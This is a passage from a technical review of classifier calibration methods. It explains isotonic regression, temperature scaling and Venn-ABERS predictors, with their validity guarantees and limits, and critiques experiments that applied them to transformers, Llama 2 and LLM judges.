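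where $\pi_b$ is the true frequency in bin $b$, $\hat{\pi}_b$ the observed one, $\hat{V}_b$ the variance of the labels in the bin and $N_b$ the number of examples. With ten bins, 1,000 examples in each and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is 0.07 for a bin where half the labels are 1, and 0.03 for a bin where 99% are. With 100 examples per bin, the margin for the evenly split bin is 0.34, which is too wide to be useful. To get bins of equal size, they use a small part of the calibration set to place the boundaries and the rest to estimate the frequencies.

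Isotonic regression is not one-to-one either, because pooled examples share a value, so the theorem does not rule it out. Van der Laan and Alaa cite a result that its mean squared calibration error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$ with $n$ independent calibration examples, so a calibration set eight times as large reduces the error to about a quarter. For histogram binning with $K$ bins, the rate is $K \log(n/K)/n$. These rates describe large samples and don't give a margin of error for a particular calibration set.

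The archive is an extreme case, with labels that jump between 0 and 1 at arbitrarily close scores. In practice, the frequency usually changes gradually with the score, and a smooth curve can then be very accurate. The theorem therefore shows that the success of temperature scaling depends on an assumption about the data, but it isn't evidence that the method works badly. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of any correction. One can fit a smooth curve first and then bin its outputs, although all cases in a bin then receive the same probability.

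### Choosing between a stiff and a flexible curve

A stiff curve such as temperature scaling needs little data, but some of its error may remain however much data it gets. In the beta calibration example, the classifier's scores of 0.982 should be 0.880, while its scores of 0.018 are correct. Suppose these are its only two scores and they are equally common. The classifier is right 88.0% of the time on the high scores and 98.2% on the low ones, or 93.1% overall. Temperature scaling then gives 0.931 and 0.069, each wrong by about 0.05, even with a large calibration set. ECE for the chosen class is still zero, because the confidence in every prediction is 0.931, which matches the overall accuracy.

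Histogram binning would estimate the two frequencies separately and approach the correct values. With fewer than about 12 calibration examples per score, however, its mean squared error is larger than temperature scaling's because of chance errors. Binning needs many more examples to do better on log loss, because 12 cases with the low score have an 81% chance of containing no positive, and binning would then output exactly 0. Real scores are spread over the whole range, so a flexible method needs this much data in every part of it.

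The results of Guo and colleagues show the same trade-off. The table gives ECE with 15 bins. The calibration sets had 5,000 images for each of the two CIFAR collections, 872 film reviews and 1,097 Reuters articles.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
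| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Reuters articles, eight classes | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

Matrix scaling made both CIFAR-100 networks much worse, since it fitted 10,100 numbers to 5,000 images. With ten classes and the same number of images, it did nearly as well as temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro review later studies which found that penalizing large adjustments makes matrix scaling competitive. With two classes, all four corrections gave almost the same result. None of the four improved the network for the Reuters articles, which was already well calibrated. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, similarly report that a well-tuned random forest, a classifier that averages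 many decision trees, did at least as well as the leading corrections.

A few hundred calibration examples are usually enough only for temperature or Platt scaling, while isotonic regression is a reasonable choice with several thousand for each class. If the choice is unclear, one can compare the methods, and the uncorrected probabilities, by cross-validation on the calibration set. The comparison should use log loss or the Brier score, not ECE alone.

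## How Venn-ABERS predictors work and what they guarantee

To avoid the false certainty of plain isotonic regression, Venn-ABERS prediction fits the curve twice, once with the new example labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and outputs both resulting probabilities. One of the two is always calibrated, in a precise but limited sense, for any data distribution and any calibration set size.

### Venn prediction

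The method is a special case of Venn prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed in 2003. A Venn predictor sorts examples into groups and uses the share of a group's examples labeled 1 as a probability. The new example also belongs in a group, but its label is unknown, so the predictor tries both 0 and 1.

Suppose a spam filter groups messages by whether the sender is in the user's address book. The calibration set contains nine messages from unknown senders, and six of them are spam. A new message arrives from an unknown sender. If the filter adds it to the group as legitimate, 6 of the 10 messages are spam, and if the filter adds it as spam, 7 of the 10 are. The prediction is the pair (0.6, 0.7).

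In general, let $G_y$ be the group of the new example after the predictor has added it with label $y$. Then

$$p_y = \frac{\text{number of examples in } G_y \text{ with label 1}}{\text{number of examples in } G_y}, \qquad y = 0, 1.$$

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, require only that the grouping rule not depend on the order of the examples, so shuffling them never changes which ones share a group. The rule may use anything else, including the labels. If it uses the labels, the new example's group can depend on the label it receives.

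The choice of rule determines how useful the prediction is. If all examples form one group, and $k$ of $n$ calibration examples have label 1, every new example gets the pair

$$\left(\frac{k}{n+1}, \frac{k+1}{n+1}\right).$$

If all examples fall into one group, the two numbers are very close but ignore the input. The pair is always (0, 1) when every example forms its own group, which gives no information about the label. A good rule makes each group large enough for the two numbers to be close, with examples similar enough for the share of 1s to be informative.

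### Groups from isotonic regression

Vovk and Petej use isotonic regression to form the groups. Examples with the same fitted value make up one group, and pooling ensures that this value is the share of 1s in the group. "ABERS" is made up of the initials of the five statisticians who introduced the underlying technique.

In its original form, the method repeats four steps for each possible label $y$ of the new example:

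1. Add the new example, with label $y$, to the training set.
2. Train the model on the enlarged set.
3. Score every example with the trained model, including the new one.
4. Fit isotonic regression to the scores and labels, and report the fitted value of the new example as $p_y$.

This version uses every labelled example both to train the model and to calibrate it. It needs two training runs for each prediction, so classifying 10,000 messages with a fine-tuned transformer would take 20,000 rounds of fine-tuning, which Giovannotti calls absolutely infeasible.

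Vovk and Petej also tested a shortcut that trains the model once, on the labelled examples alone, and repeats only the isotonic fit. It predicted about as well as the original in their experiments, but they prove that it can fail. Their counterexample uses a model that memorizes its training examples. Half of all inputs are positive numbers, of which 2/3 have label 1, and half are negative numbers, of which 1/3 have label 1. The model gives a score of 0 to negative numbers it saw in training, 1 to positive numbers it saw in training, and 2 to everything else, so every new example scores above the whole training set. If the new example is labelled 0, the isotonic fit pools it with the training examples that scored 1 and gives it a probability of about 2/3. If it is labelled 1, the fit gives it 1. The pair is therefore about (2/3, 1) for every new example, although only half of them have label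 1.

The shortcut fails because the model scores its training examples differently from new ones, so their scores are not exchangeable. The original method avoids this by also training on the new example.

### The inductive version

The inductive Venn-ABERS predictor, or IVAP, of Vovk and colleagues restores exchangeability by keeping the calibration set out of training:

1. Split the labelled data into a proper training set and a calibration set of $k$ examples.
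2. Train the model on the proper training set only.
3. Compute the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, whose labels are $y_1, \dots, y_k$.
4. For a new example with score $s$, fit isotonic regression to $(s_1, y_1), \dots, (s_k, y_k), (s, 0)$ and call the result $f_0$.
5. Fit it again to $(s_1, y_1), \dots, (s_k, y_k), (s, 1)$ and call the result $f_1$.
6. Output the probability pair $(p_0, p_1) = (f_0(s), f_1(s))$.

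An IVAP is therefore a form of post-hoc calibration and works with any classifier that outputs a score. Isotonic regression alone determines values only at the calibration scores, so it needs an added rule for the scores between them. An IVAP needs no such rule because each of its fits includes the new score. The probability from the fit that labels the new example 0 is always smaller than the probability from the fit that labels it 1.

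Steps 4 and 5 don't require two new fits per example, because the pair depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores. With $k$ distinct calibration scores, the new score either ties with one of them or falls in one of $k + 1$ gaps, so a program can compute all the answers in advance. Vovk and colleagues do this by moving an imaginary new example past one calibration score at a time and updating the stretched-string solution after each move. This preparation takes time proportional to $k \log k$, like a single isotonic fit. Each prediction is then a binary search, which needs about 14 comparisons for 10,000 calibration examples. For a transformer, the search takes negligible time compared with computing the score.

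### A worked example

The calibration set used for isotonic regression has six examples, with scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

Suppose a new example has a score of 0.7. If it is given label 0, the labels in order of score are 0, 0, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 1, where bold marks the new example. The 1 at score 0.4 comes before two 0s, so the procedure pools all three and gives them their average, 1/3. If the new example is given label 1, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, **1**, 1, 1. Only the examples at 0.4 and 0.6 need pooling, and the new example keeps its value of 1. The pair is (1/3, 1).

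If the new example has a score of 0.95 and we give it label 0, the labels in score order are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, **0**. The new example is pooled with the two 1s just before it, and all three get the value 2/3. If we give it label 1 instead, it isn't pooled with any 0s, so its value is 1. The pair is (2/3, 1).

The table gives the pair for every gap. Its last column merges the pair into one probability, by a formula derived below.

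| New score | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Above 0.9 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The pairs are wide because one extra label has a large effect among only six. With thousands of calibration examples, the two numbers are usually close together. Vovk and Petej advise users to keep both numbers, since a wide pair is a warning that the estimate is based on little data.

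### Merging the pair into one probability

Most decisions and most measures of accuracy require a single probability $p$. Vovk and Petej choose it so that the worst-case cost of not knowing the label is as small as possible. If the label turns out to be 1, the appropriate member of the pair was $p_1$, and stating $p$ instead adds

$$\log p_1 - \log p$$

to the log loss. If the label turns out to be 0, the appropriate member was $p_0$, and the extra loss is

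$$\log(1 - p_0) - \log(1 - p).$$

Raising $p$ lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That requires $p_1/p = (1-p_0)/(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

One can read the formula as giving label 1 a weight of $p_1$ and label 0 a weight of $1 - p_0$, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

For the score of 0.7, the merged value is $1/(1 - \tfrac13 + 1) = 0.6$, and the extra loss is 0.51 with either label. For the score of 0.95, the merged value is $1/(1 - \tfrac23 + 1) = 0.75$, and the extra loss is 0.29 with either label. Plain isotonic regression gives the score of 0.95 a probability of 1, so the log loss is infinite if the label is 0. With the merged value, the log loss in that case is 1.39.

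The merged value moves closer to 0 or 1 only as evidence accumulates. If the $r$ highest-scoring calibration examples all have label 1, a new example that scores above them usually gets the pair $(r/(r+1), 1)$, which merges to $(r+1)/(r+2)$. Two positives give 0.75 and a hundred give 0.99. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015), the full version of their conference paper, shows that merged values always stay within the limits of Platt's safeguard (0.2 and 0.8 for the six examples), with no need to choose a cutoff.

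Using the Brier score in place of log loss leads to a different formula. With $\bar{p}$ as the midpoint of the pair,

$$p = \bar{p} + (p_1 - p_0)\left(\tfrac12 - \bar{p}\right),$$

which moves the midpoint toward 1/2, and moves it further when the pair is wide. The two example scores then give 0.56 and 0.72. In the experiments of Vovk and colleagues, the choice between the formulas made practically no difference.

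A reviewer of their paper suggested a simpler way to avoid infinite losses by adding two dummy examples to the calibration set, one with an infinitely high score and label 0 and the other with an infinitely low score and label 1. Ordinary isotonic regression on the six examples would then give probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3. This method produces a single curve, but the Venn-ABERS validity theorem does not apply to it.

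### The validity theorem

Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the members of the pair, seen as random quantities that depend on the calibration set and the new example. Let $P_Y$ be the member that matches the true label, so $P_1$ if $Y = 1$ and $P_0$ if $Y = 0$. If the calibration examples and the new example are independent draws from one distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid P_Y) = P_Y.$$

This means the matching member is perfectly calibrated. The equation holds exactly for any calibration set size, trained model and data distribution.

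The proof is a short argument about the order in which examples arrive. If a new example scores 0.95 and has true label 0, we can run isotonic regression on it together with the six calibration examples. The seven fitted values, in order of score, are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. If we know these seven examples but not which arrived last, each is equally likely to be the last, because the examples are exchangeable.

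Whichever example arrived last, adding it to the other six with its true label gives the same seven examples and so the same fit. The member of its pair that matches its true label is therefore its value in that fit. If the last arrival was one of the three highest-scoring examples, that value is 2/3, and the chance of label 1 is also 2/3 because two of those three have label 1. If it was one of the middle two, the value and the chance are both 1/2, since one of the two has label 1. If it was one of the lowest two, both are 0, since neither has label 1. This equality holds for every other collection of seven examples, so it also holds on average over all of them.

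The argument relies on exchangeability and on the fact that each fitted value equals the average label of the examples that share it. Van der Laan and Alaa state the theorem for exchangeable data. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) builds a broader theory on the same link between calibration on the fitted data and calibration on the next case. Temperature scaling does not make fitted values equal average labels in this way, so fitting a temperature twice would give two probabilities without the guarantee.

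The proof does not require examples with higher scores to be more likely to have label 1. If the model ranks examples badly, isotonic regression pools most of them into large groups, and the pair stays valid but gives little information beyond the base rate. The score also does not have to be a single number. Vovk and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if one combines the scores of two models, ranking one example above another only if both models do.

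Vovk and Petej also prove a converse, which applies to any method that outputs a set of probabilities and ignores the order of its data. If some rule for choosing a probability from the set also ignores the order of the calibration data and is perfectly calibrated for every distribution, the set must contain the output of some Venn predictor.

### Limits of the guarantee

The limits are visible in the smallest possible case, where a Venn predictor puts all examples in one group and the calibration set is a single message. Suppose 30% of all messages are spam.

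| Calibration label | New label | Pair | Matching member | Chance of this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 49% |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 21% |
| 1 | 0 | (1/2, 1) | 1/2 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1) | 1 | 9% |

The theorem holds here. When the matching member is 0, the new message is never spam, and when it is 1, the message is always spam. When it is 1/2, the two middle rows are equally likely, so the message is spam half the time.

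But a user can't tell which member matches without knowing the label, so Van der Laan and Alaa call the matching member the oracle prediction. Neither member is calibrated if the user always picks it. For instance, when the calibration label is 0, $p_0$ is 0, but 30% of new messages are spam.

Merging the two probabilities into one does not preserve the guarantee. The merged value is 1/3 when the calibration label is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1, but the chance of spam is 30% either way. Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that merged probabilities lose the theoretical guarantee, and defend them by their accuracy in experiments.

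The guarantee is also marginal, so it can fail for the particular calibration set a user has. If the single label in that set is 0, only the first two rows of the table apply, and the matching member is 1/2 only when the new message is spam. The spam rate among cases where the matching member is 1/2 is therefore 100%, rather than the 50% that calibration requires.

A larger calibration set makes all of this less severe, but the width of the pair still measures only how far one additional label can move the estimate, not how far the whole calibration set may be from typical. With 1,000 messages, the pair is always about 0.001 wide. The number of spam messages in the calibration set varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, and it is 330 or more in about 2% of cases. A user with exactly 330 gets the pair (0.3297, 0.3307) for every message, and both numbers are 0.03 too high.

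Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, take the theorem to mean that the output is approximately calibrated if the interval is narrow enough. This is reasonable in that any number inside a narrow interval is close to the matching member, which is calibrated. But the theorem does not bound the error for one calibration set, as the user with 330 spam messages shows.

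Van der Laan and Alaa prove that, as the calibration set grows, each of the two fitted curves approaches calibration at the same rate as ordinary isotonic regression. This holds for each curve separately and for the particular calibration set used, provided the data are independent and meet a mild regularity condition. With enough data, it therefore hardly matters which of the two is the right one.

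The theorem implies that the rate of label 1 must lie between the average of $p_0$ and the average of $p_1$, with all three taken over calibration sets and new examples. We can state this condition without knowing a new example's label. In the one-message case the averages are 0.15 and 0.65, and the true rate is 0.30. The memorizing model above violates the condition, and Vovk and Petej use this violation to prove that the shortcut is not valid.

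### Why the pair is not a confidence interval

The range between the pair is not guaranteed to contain the true probability for the example in question, even when the data are independent and identically distributed. Manokhin and Grønhaug incorrectly write in their 2026 benchmark of calibration methods that the interval is "guaranteed to contain the true probability" for such data, but their measurements do not depend on this claim.

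A Venn predictor can satisfy the validity theorem even if its interval doesn't contain the true probability for a particular message. Suppose a predictor ignores its input, and 300 of 1,000 calibration messages are spam. It then gives every new message the pair (0.2997, 0.3007). If one new message is a well-known scam with a 99% chance of being spam, and another is from the user's mother and has a chance close to zero, the interval contains neither probability, but the predictor still satisfies the theorem. An IVAP does the same if its model gives every message the same score, because isotonic regression then treats all of them as one group.

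The interval does not even reliably contain the average rate. If 30% of all messages are spam, an interval based on 1,000 calibration messages contains 0.30 only when exactly 300 of them are spam, which happens in about 3% of calibration sets.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that no method, however good its model, can guarantee informative intervals that contain the true probability for a new input. Suppose a method's interval contains that probability at least 90% of the time, for every possible distribution. If no two inputs are ever exactly alike, the interval must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time. Since the label is 0 or 1, at least 90% of the intervals would have to extend to one end of the scale.

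The proof uses the same archive argument that rules out guarantees for one-to-one corrections. Gupta and colleagues derived a minimum margin of 0.2 in that argument, which corresponds to intervals at least 0.4 wide on average. Venn-ABERS pairs become much narrower than that, so they cannot have this kind of coverage.

Venn-ABERS can offer a guarantee that holds for every distribution because it estimates the rate of label 1 among cases with the same output, which is easier than estimating the probability of label 1 for one particular input.

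### Cross-Venn-ABERS prediction

An IVAP cannot train its model on the calibration examples, which is a loss when labels are scarce. The cross-Venn-ABERS predictor, also by Vovk and colleagues, uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. It divides the labelled data into $K$ parts, often five or ten, and uses each part in turn to calibrate a model trained on the others. A new example therefore receives $K$ pairs $(p_0^1, p_1^1), \dots, (p_0^K, p_1^K)$.

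The same worst-case argument merges them. One adds up the extra log loss relative to all $K$ pairs, once for label 1 and once for label 0, and makes the two sums equal. The result is

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{GM}(p_1)}{\mathrm{GM}(1 - p_0) + \mathrm{GM}(p_1)},$$

where GM is the geometric mean, the $K$th root of the product of the $K$ values. If two parts give the pairs (1/3, 1) and (2/3, 1), then $\mathrm{GM}(p_1) = 1$ and $\mathrm{GM}(1 - p_0) = \sqrt{\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13} = 0.47$, so the merged value is 0.68.

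Each of the $K$ predictors satisfies the validity theorem separately, but their combination has no proven guarantee. Experiments by Vovk and colleagues suggest that it remains well calibrated. The method also requires training $K$ models and running all of them on each new example. This takes little compute with decision trees, but with transformers and ten parts it means fine-tuning and running ten transformers.

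### More than two classes

The grouping used in Venn prediction extends directly to more than two classes. With $K$ possible labels, the predictor adds the new example with each label in turn and reports the share of every class in the example's group, which gives $K$ probability distributions instead of two numbers. The distribution computed with the true label is again calibrated. Isotonic regression extends less easily because it needs a single order from low to high, and classes such as "sport", "politics" and "science" have no such order.

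Like other two-class corrections, IVAPs can be extended to more than two classes. One can run an IVAP for each class against all the others, merge each pair of probabilities, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Merged values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each pair has a guarantee before merging, but the final distribution has none, and rescaling can change probabilities that were accurate.

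If a user only needs to know how far to trust the model's top answer, a single IVAP is enough. Its score is the model's confidence in that answer, and its label is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is an ordinary two-label problem, so the validity theorem applies unchanged. The same construction works for a language model that answers in free text. The output doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. Giovannotti tested only two classes but points to multiclass methods by Manokhin in 2017 and by Johansson and colleagues in 2021.

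### Other outcomes and other losses

Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method from labels of 0 and 1 to any outcome and any smooth loss function. Like the original, their procedure goes through each value $y$ that the new outcome could take. It adds the new example with outcome $y$, recalibrates the model on the enlarged set, and records the new example's prediction. The output is the set of these predictions.

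Let $\partial\ell(f, y)$ be the slope of the loss $\ell$ as the prediction $f$ changes. The calibration method used inside the procedure must make these slopes sum to zero within every group of examples that share a fitted value, so that no change to the group's common prediction could lower its loss. This condition replaces the requirement that the fitted value equal the group's average label, and is equivalent to it for squared error. The prediction in the set that corresponds to the unknown true outcome is then perfectly calibrated for the chosen loss, again in the marginal sense.

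With squared error as its loss, the method predicts quantities such as prices or waiting times. Van der Laan and Alaa had introduced this version a year earlier, in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024). Finding the ends of the set takes only two fits, one with the smallest possible outcome and one with the largest, rather than one for every possible outcome, because raising one outcome can never lower an isotonic fit.

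That shortcut fails if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, because an infinite outcome would produce an infinite interval. Petej and Vovk solve this by limiting the new outcome to the range of the calibration outcomes, and the guarantee applies to this limited outcome. With 999 calibration examples, the original outcome falls inside that range with a probability of at least 99.8%. Petej and Vovk had hoped the method would also make standard regression models more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than they expected and disappeared on small datasets.

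Conformal prediction is a special case of the same framework, with a loss designed for quantiles (values that an outcome stays below with a chosen probability).

Van der Laan and Alaa also address a weakness of ordinary calibration, which can hide opposite errors in different groups of people or messages. Their Venn multicalibration adjusts the model with a chosen family of functions $g$ of the input, and the resulting set contains a prediction $f$ that satisfies

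$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\,(Y - f(X))\bigr] = 0$$

for every function in the family. If $g$ is 1 for English messages and 0 for all others, the average prediction for English messages matches their actual rate of spam. The family can include many overlapping groups at once. This condition concerns only the average within each group, so the prediction can still be too high for some English messages and too low for others.

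More groups also require more data. In tests with outcomes scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sets had an average width of 0.009 on a dataset with 4,354 calibration examples and 18 input features. On another dataset, with 797 calibration examples and 101 features, the average width was 0.665. The guarantee still held, but sets that wide are nearly useless as predictions. On the second dataset, the calibrated member of the set had a much lower error than an ordinary one-number correction (0.006 against 0.021), but only someone who already knew the outcomes could have identified it.

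## Venn-ABERS predictors tested on transformers and other classifiers

The validity theorem covers whichever member of the probability pair matches the true label, but most applications merge the pair into one probability, which has no guarantee, so its accuracy has to be tested experimentally. In experiments so far, Venn-ABERS prediction has clearly improved badly calibrated classifiers and done about as well as the best simpler correction, but it has often made well-calibrated classifiers slightly worse.

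### Four transformers on four language tasks

Giovannotti fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which have between 11 and 143 million parameters, on four tasks with two possible labels:

- **Paraphrase:** do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing? One pair that does is "How should I make myself brave?" and "How can I be more brave?"
- **Questions:** is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage yes or no? This collection is called BoolQ.
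- **Grammar:** is a sentence acceptable English?
- **Reviews:** is an extract from a film review positive?

Each model had two versions. The default version was trained on the whole training set, while the IVAP version was trained on 75% of it and calibrated on 15% (the paper does not explain the other 10%). The calibration set had about 48,500 examples for the paraphrase task but only 1,100 to 1,400 for each of the other tasks. The table shows results averaged over the four models.

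| Task | Test examples | ECE, default | ECE, IVAP | Log loss, default | Log loss, IVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 40,430 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Questions | 1,635 | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Grammar | 1,063 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Reviews | 2,210 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

IVAP lowered ECE and log loss for every model on every task. It also made ECE more consistent. Across all training runs, ECE ranged from about 0.01 to 0.15 for default models and never exceeded 0.05 for IVAP models. This matters to a developer who trains a model only once and can't know whether that run was lucky.

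Giovannotti suggests that the paraphrase models came out best because their calibration set was so large. Their test set was also much larger, and even a perfectly calibrated predictor has a positive ECE on a finite test set. For a calibrated predictor, the expected Brier score equals the average variance of a label given its stated probability. With $M$ bins and $n$ test examples, chance alone therefore produces an average ECE of at most about

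$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{M \cdot \mathrm{BS}}{n}}.$$

With ten bins and the Brier scores of the IVAP models, this limit is 0.003 for the paraphrase task, 0.026 for the question and grammar tasks, and 0.016 for the review task. Much of the remaining error on the three smaller tasks could therefore be measurement noise. We can't determine from this experiment how much worse 1,100 calibration examples are than 48,500.

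The study also describes the IVAP probabilities as evenly distributed between 0 and 1, whereas nearly all of RoBERTa's original paraphrase predictions sat at two extreme values. The new probabilities are more varied, but they can't be evenly distributed on that task. A calibrated predictor with evenly distributed probabilities would choose the wrong label a quarter of the time and have a Brier score of

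$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac16 \approx 0.167.$$

The IVAP version of RoBERTa had a Brier score of 0.067, so most of its probabilities must still have been close to 0 or 1. This is appropriate if most pairs are easy.

Giovannotti did not compare the IVAPs with any other correction, such as Platt scaling or plain isotonic regression, and left temperature scaling to future work. On the film reviews that Guo and colleagues used, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.066 to 0.018, so a single fitted temperature might have removed much of the error here too.

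### Film reviews and human ratings

The original labels in the film-review collection are ratings from 0 to 1, averaged over several people. Giovannotti rounded them to 0 or 1 for training, then also checked how closely the models' probabilities matched the original ratings.

The root mean squared difference was 0.25 to 0.29 for the default models and 0.22 to 0.23 for the IVAP versions. $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings that the probabilities explained, was −0.27 to 0.01 for the default models and 0.20 to 0.25 for the IVAP versions. A negative $R^2$ means that always predicting the average rating would have been more accurate. That constant prediction would have had a root mean squared difference of about 0.25, so the IVAP probabilities were only slightly better.

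Calibration to rounded labels could not have made the probabilities match the ratings exactly. If people rate a review 0.7 on average, its rounded label is 1, so a model that predicted the labels perfectly would give it a probability near 1, about 0.3 above its rating. The probabilities can resemble the ratings only to the extent that models give less extreme probabilities to mildly positive or negative reviews. Training on the ratings themselves would be a better way to predict them.

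### The cost of holding out labelled data

Giovannotti used the F1 score to measure how keeping calibration examples out of training affected classification. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and was averaged over both labels. The IVAP version had a lower F1 in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the same F1 in 5 and a higher one in 2. F1 fell by an average of about 1 point out of 100 on the questions and grammar tasks and a quarter of a point on the other two.

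A loss of one point is small for these test sets, since one percent of the grammar test is only about 11 sentences. Some loss is plausible, though, because the IVAP versions trained on a quarter fewer examples. The correction can also change F1 by moving borderline cases across the 0.5 cutoff. The study did not separate these two effects, which would require testing the model trained on 75% of the data without any correction.

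The validity theorem no longer applies if a developer tries to avoid the loss by calibrating first and then retraining the model on all the data, because the calibration scores then come from a different model than the new scores.

### Llama 2 and the choice of temperature

A language model that answers from a prompt alone needs no training examples, so all the labelled data can go to calibration and testing. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, took this approach with the chat version of Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, using 2,541 examples for calibration and 10,156 for testing. The prompt gave the passage and question and asked for a yes or no answer. They read the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" as the first token of its reply.

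Llama 2 has two tokens for each of these words, one for the start of a word and one for use anywhere in a word. Giovannotti and Gammerman tried both pairs, and computed the softmax both over the whole vocabulary and over just the two answer tokens. For each combination they plotted ECE against temperature, with and without an IVAP.

The uncorrected curves varied a great deal. With start-of-word tokens, the whole-vocabulary softmax had its lowest ECE at a temperature of about 1.8, and its ECE rose quickly on either side. The two-token softmax had several ECE minima, the lowest at a temperature of about 33. The IVAP curves were low and flat except at temperatures below 1. Giovannotti and Gammerman concluded that the IVAP consistently outperforms temperature scaling and does not depend on the temperature.

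The two-token softmax has only two classes, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the examples are ranked. An IVAP uses only that ranking, so its output is the same at every temperature and its curve had to be flat. The flat curve is therefore no evidence that the IVAP is more accurate than temperature scaling.

Only rounding can break this rule. The model ran in 16-bit precision, which rounds any number between about 0.9998 and 1 to 1. If the probabilities were also stored in 16 bits, then at a temperature of 0.1 every question whose logit for "Yes" is higher by more than about 0.83 would get the same score. These ties lose information, but the validity theorem still holds for tied scores. The higher ECE at low temperatures is therefore more likely to come from a numerical problem in the experiment than from the method.

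With the whole-vocabulary softmax, changing the temperature can reorder the scores, because the other tokens take a different share of the probability for each question. For the tokens that aren't restricted to the start of a word, this softmax had a high ECE at every temperature, probably because the model almost never begins a reply with that version of "Yes". If so, no temperature could have repaired these scores, since a token that isn't the model's first choice can't get more than half of the probability.

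A fair comparison would test the IVAP against temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on the same 2,541 examples, which are plenty for estimating one number. How badly other temperatures perform doesn't matter to a user who fits the temperature. The paper does not report a fitted temperature or its ECE.

The low point in ECE at a temperature of 33 isn't a good substitute. At that temperature, a logit difference of 10 gives a probability of only 0.575, so most answers probably get nearly the same probability. Near-constant predictions can have a low ECE without being informative, and minimizing log loss might well select a different temperature.

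One advantage of the IVAP over temperature scaling is that it can correct a general tendency to say yes or no. It had the best F1 score here, although temperature scaling almost matched it in one setting. With two tokens, temperature can't change F1, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Any difference in F1 must therefore come from the IVAP moving the cutoff, which suggests that Llama 2 favoured one answer too much. Platt scaling can also move the cutoff, using two fitted parameters, but the study did not include it.

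A second experiment, on film reviews, gave similar results with 2,371 calibration and 9,484 test examples. Calibration was worse with one pair of tokens, probably because the vocabulary had no token matching "Neg" and the score for "Neg" was always set to 0.

### Two probability pairs from Llama 2

In their conference slides, Giovannotti and Gammerman show two of the pairs from this experiment. When the model was asked whether New Balance and Nike are the same company, its scores led to a pair of (0.00, 0.04) for "Yes", which merges to 0.038. When it was asked whether the band System of a Down has two singers, its scores led to (0.493, 0.507), which merges to 0.5.

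The slides label the first example "high confidence" and the second "low confidence". These labels describe the merged probabilities, but the second pair is narrower. Its width shows that one more label would hardly change the estimate for questions with similar scores, even though that estimate is close to 50%.

The second pair fits a group of roughly 70 calibration questions, half of them with the answer "yes", since 35/71 is 0.493 and 36/71 is 0.507. A rate estimated from 70 examples has a standard error of about 0.06, four times the width of the pair.

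### Scores that rank answers badly

An IVAP can only be as informative as the order of its scores. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied language models that give verdicts on the work of other systems. For three Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the probability of the verdict's tokens had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

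With scores in this order, an IVAP would give nearly every verdict a probability close to the judge's overall accuracy, so the probabilities wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68, but relying on this would be risky unless the original scores also ranked verdicts backwards on new tasks.

Qi and colleagues instead built a better score by using logistic regression to combine three signals from the judge's written reasoning, including whether the judge's individual checks agreed with its verdict. The AUROC for the Qwen models rose to between 0.56 and 0.70. They calibrated this score with Platt scaling, but an IVAP could calibrate it too.

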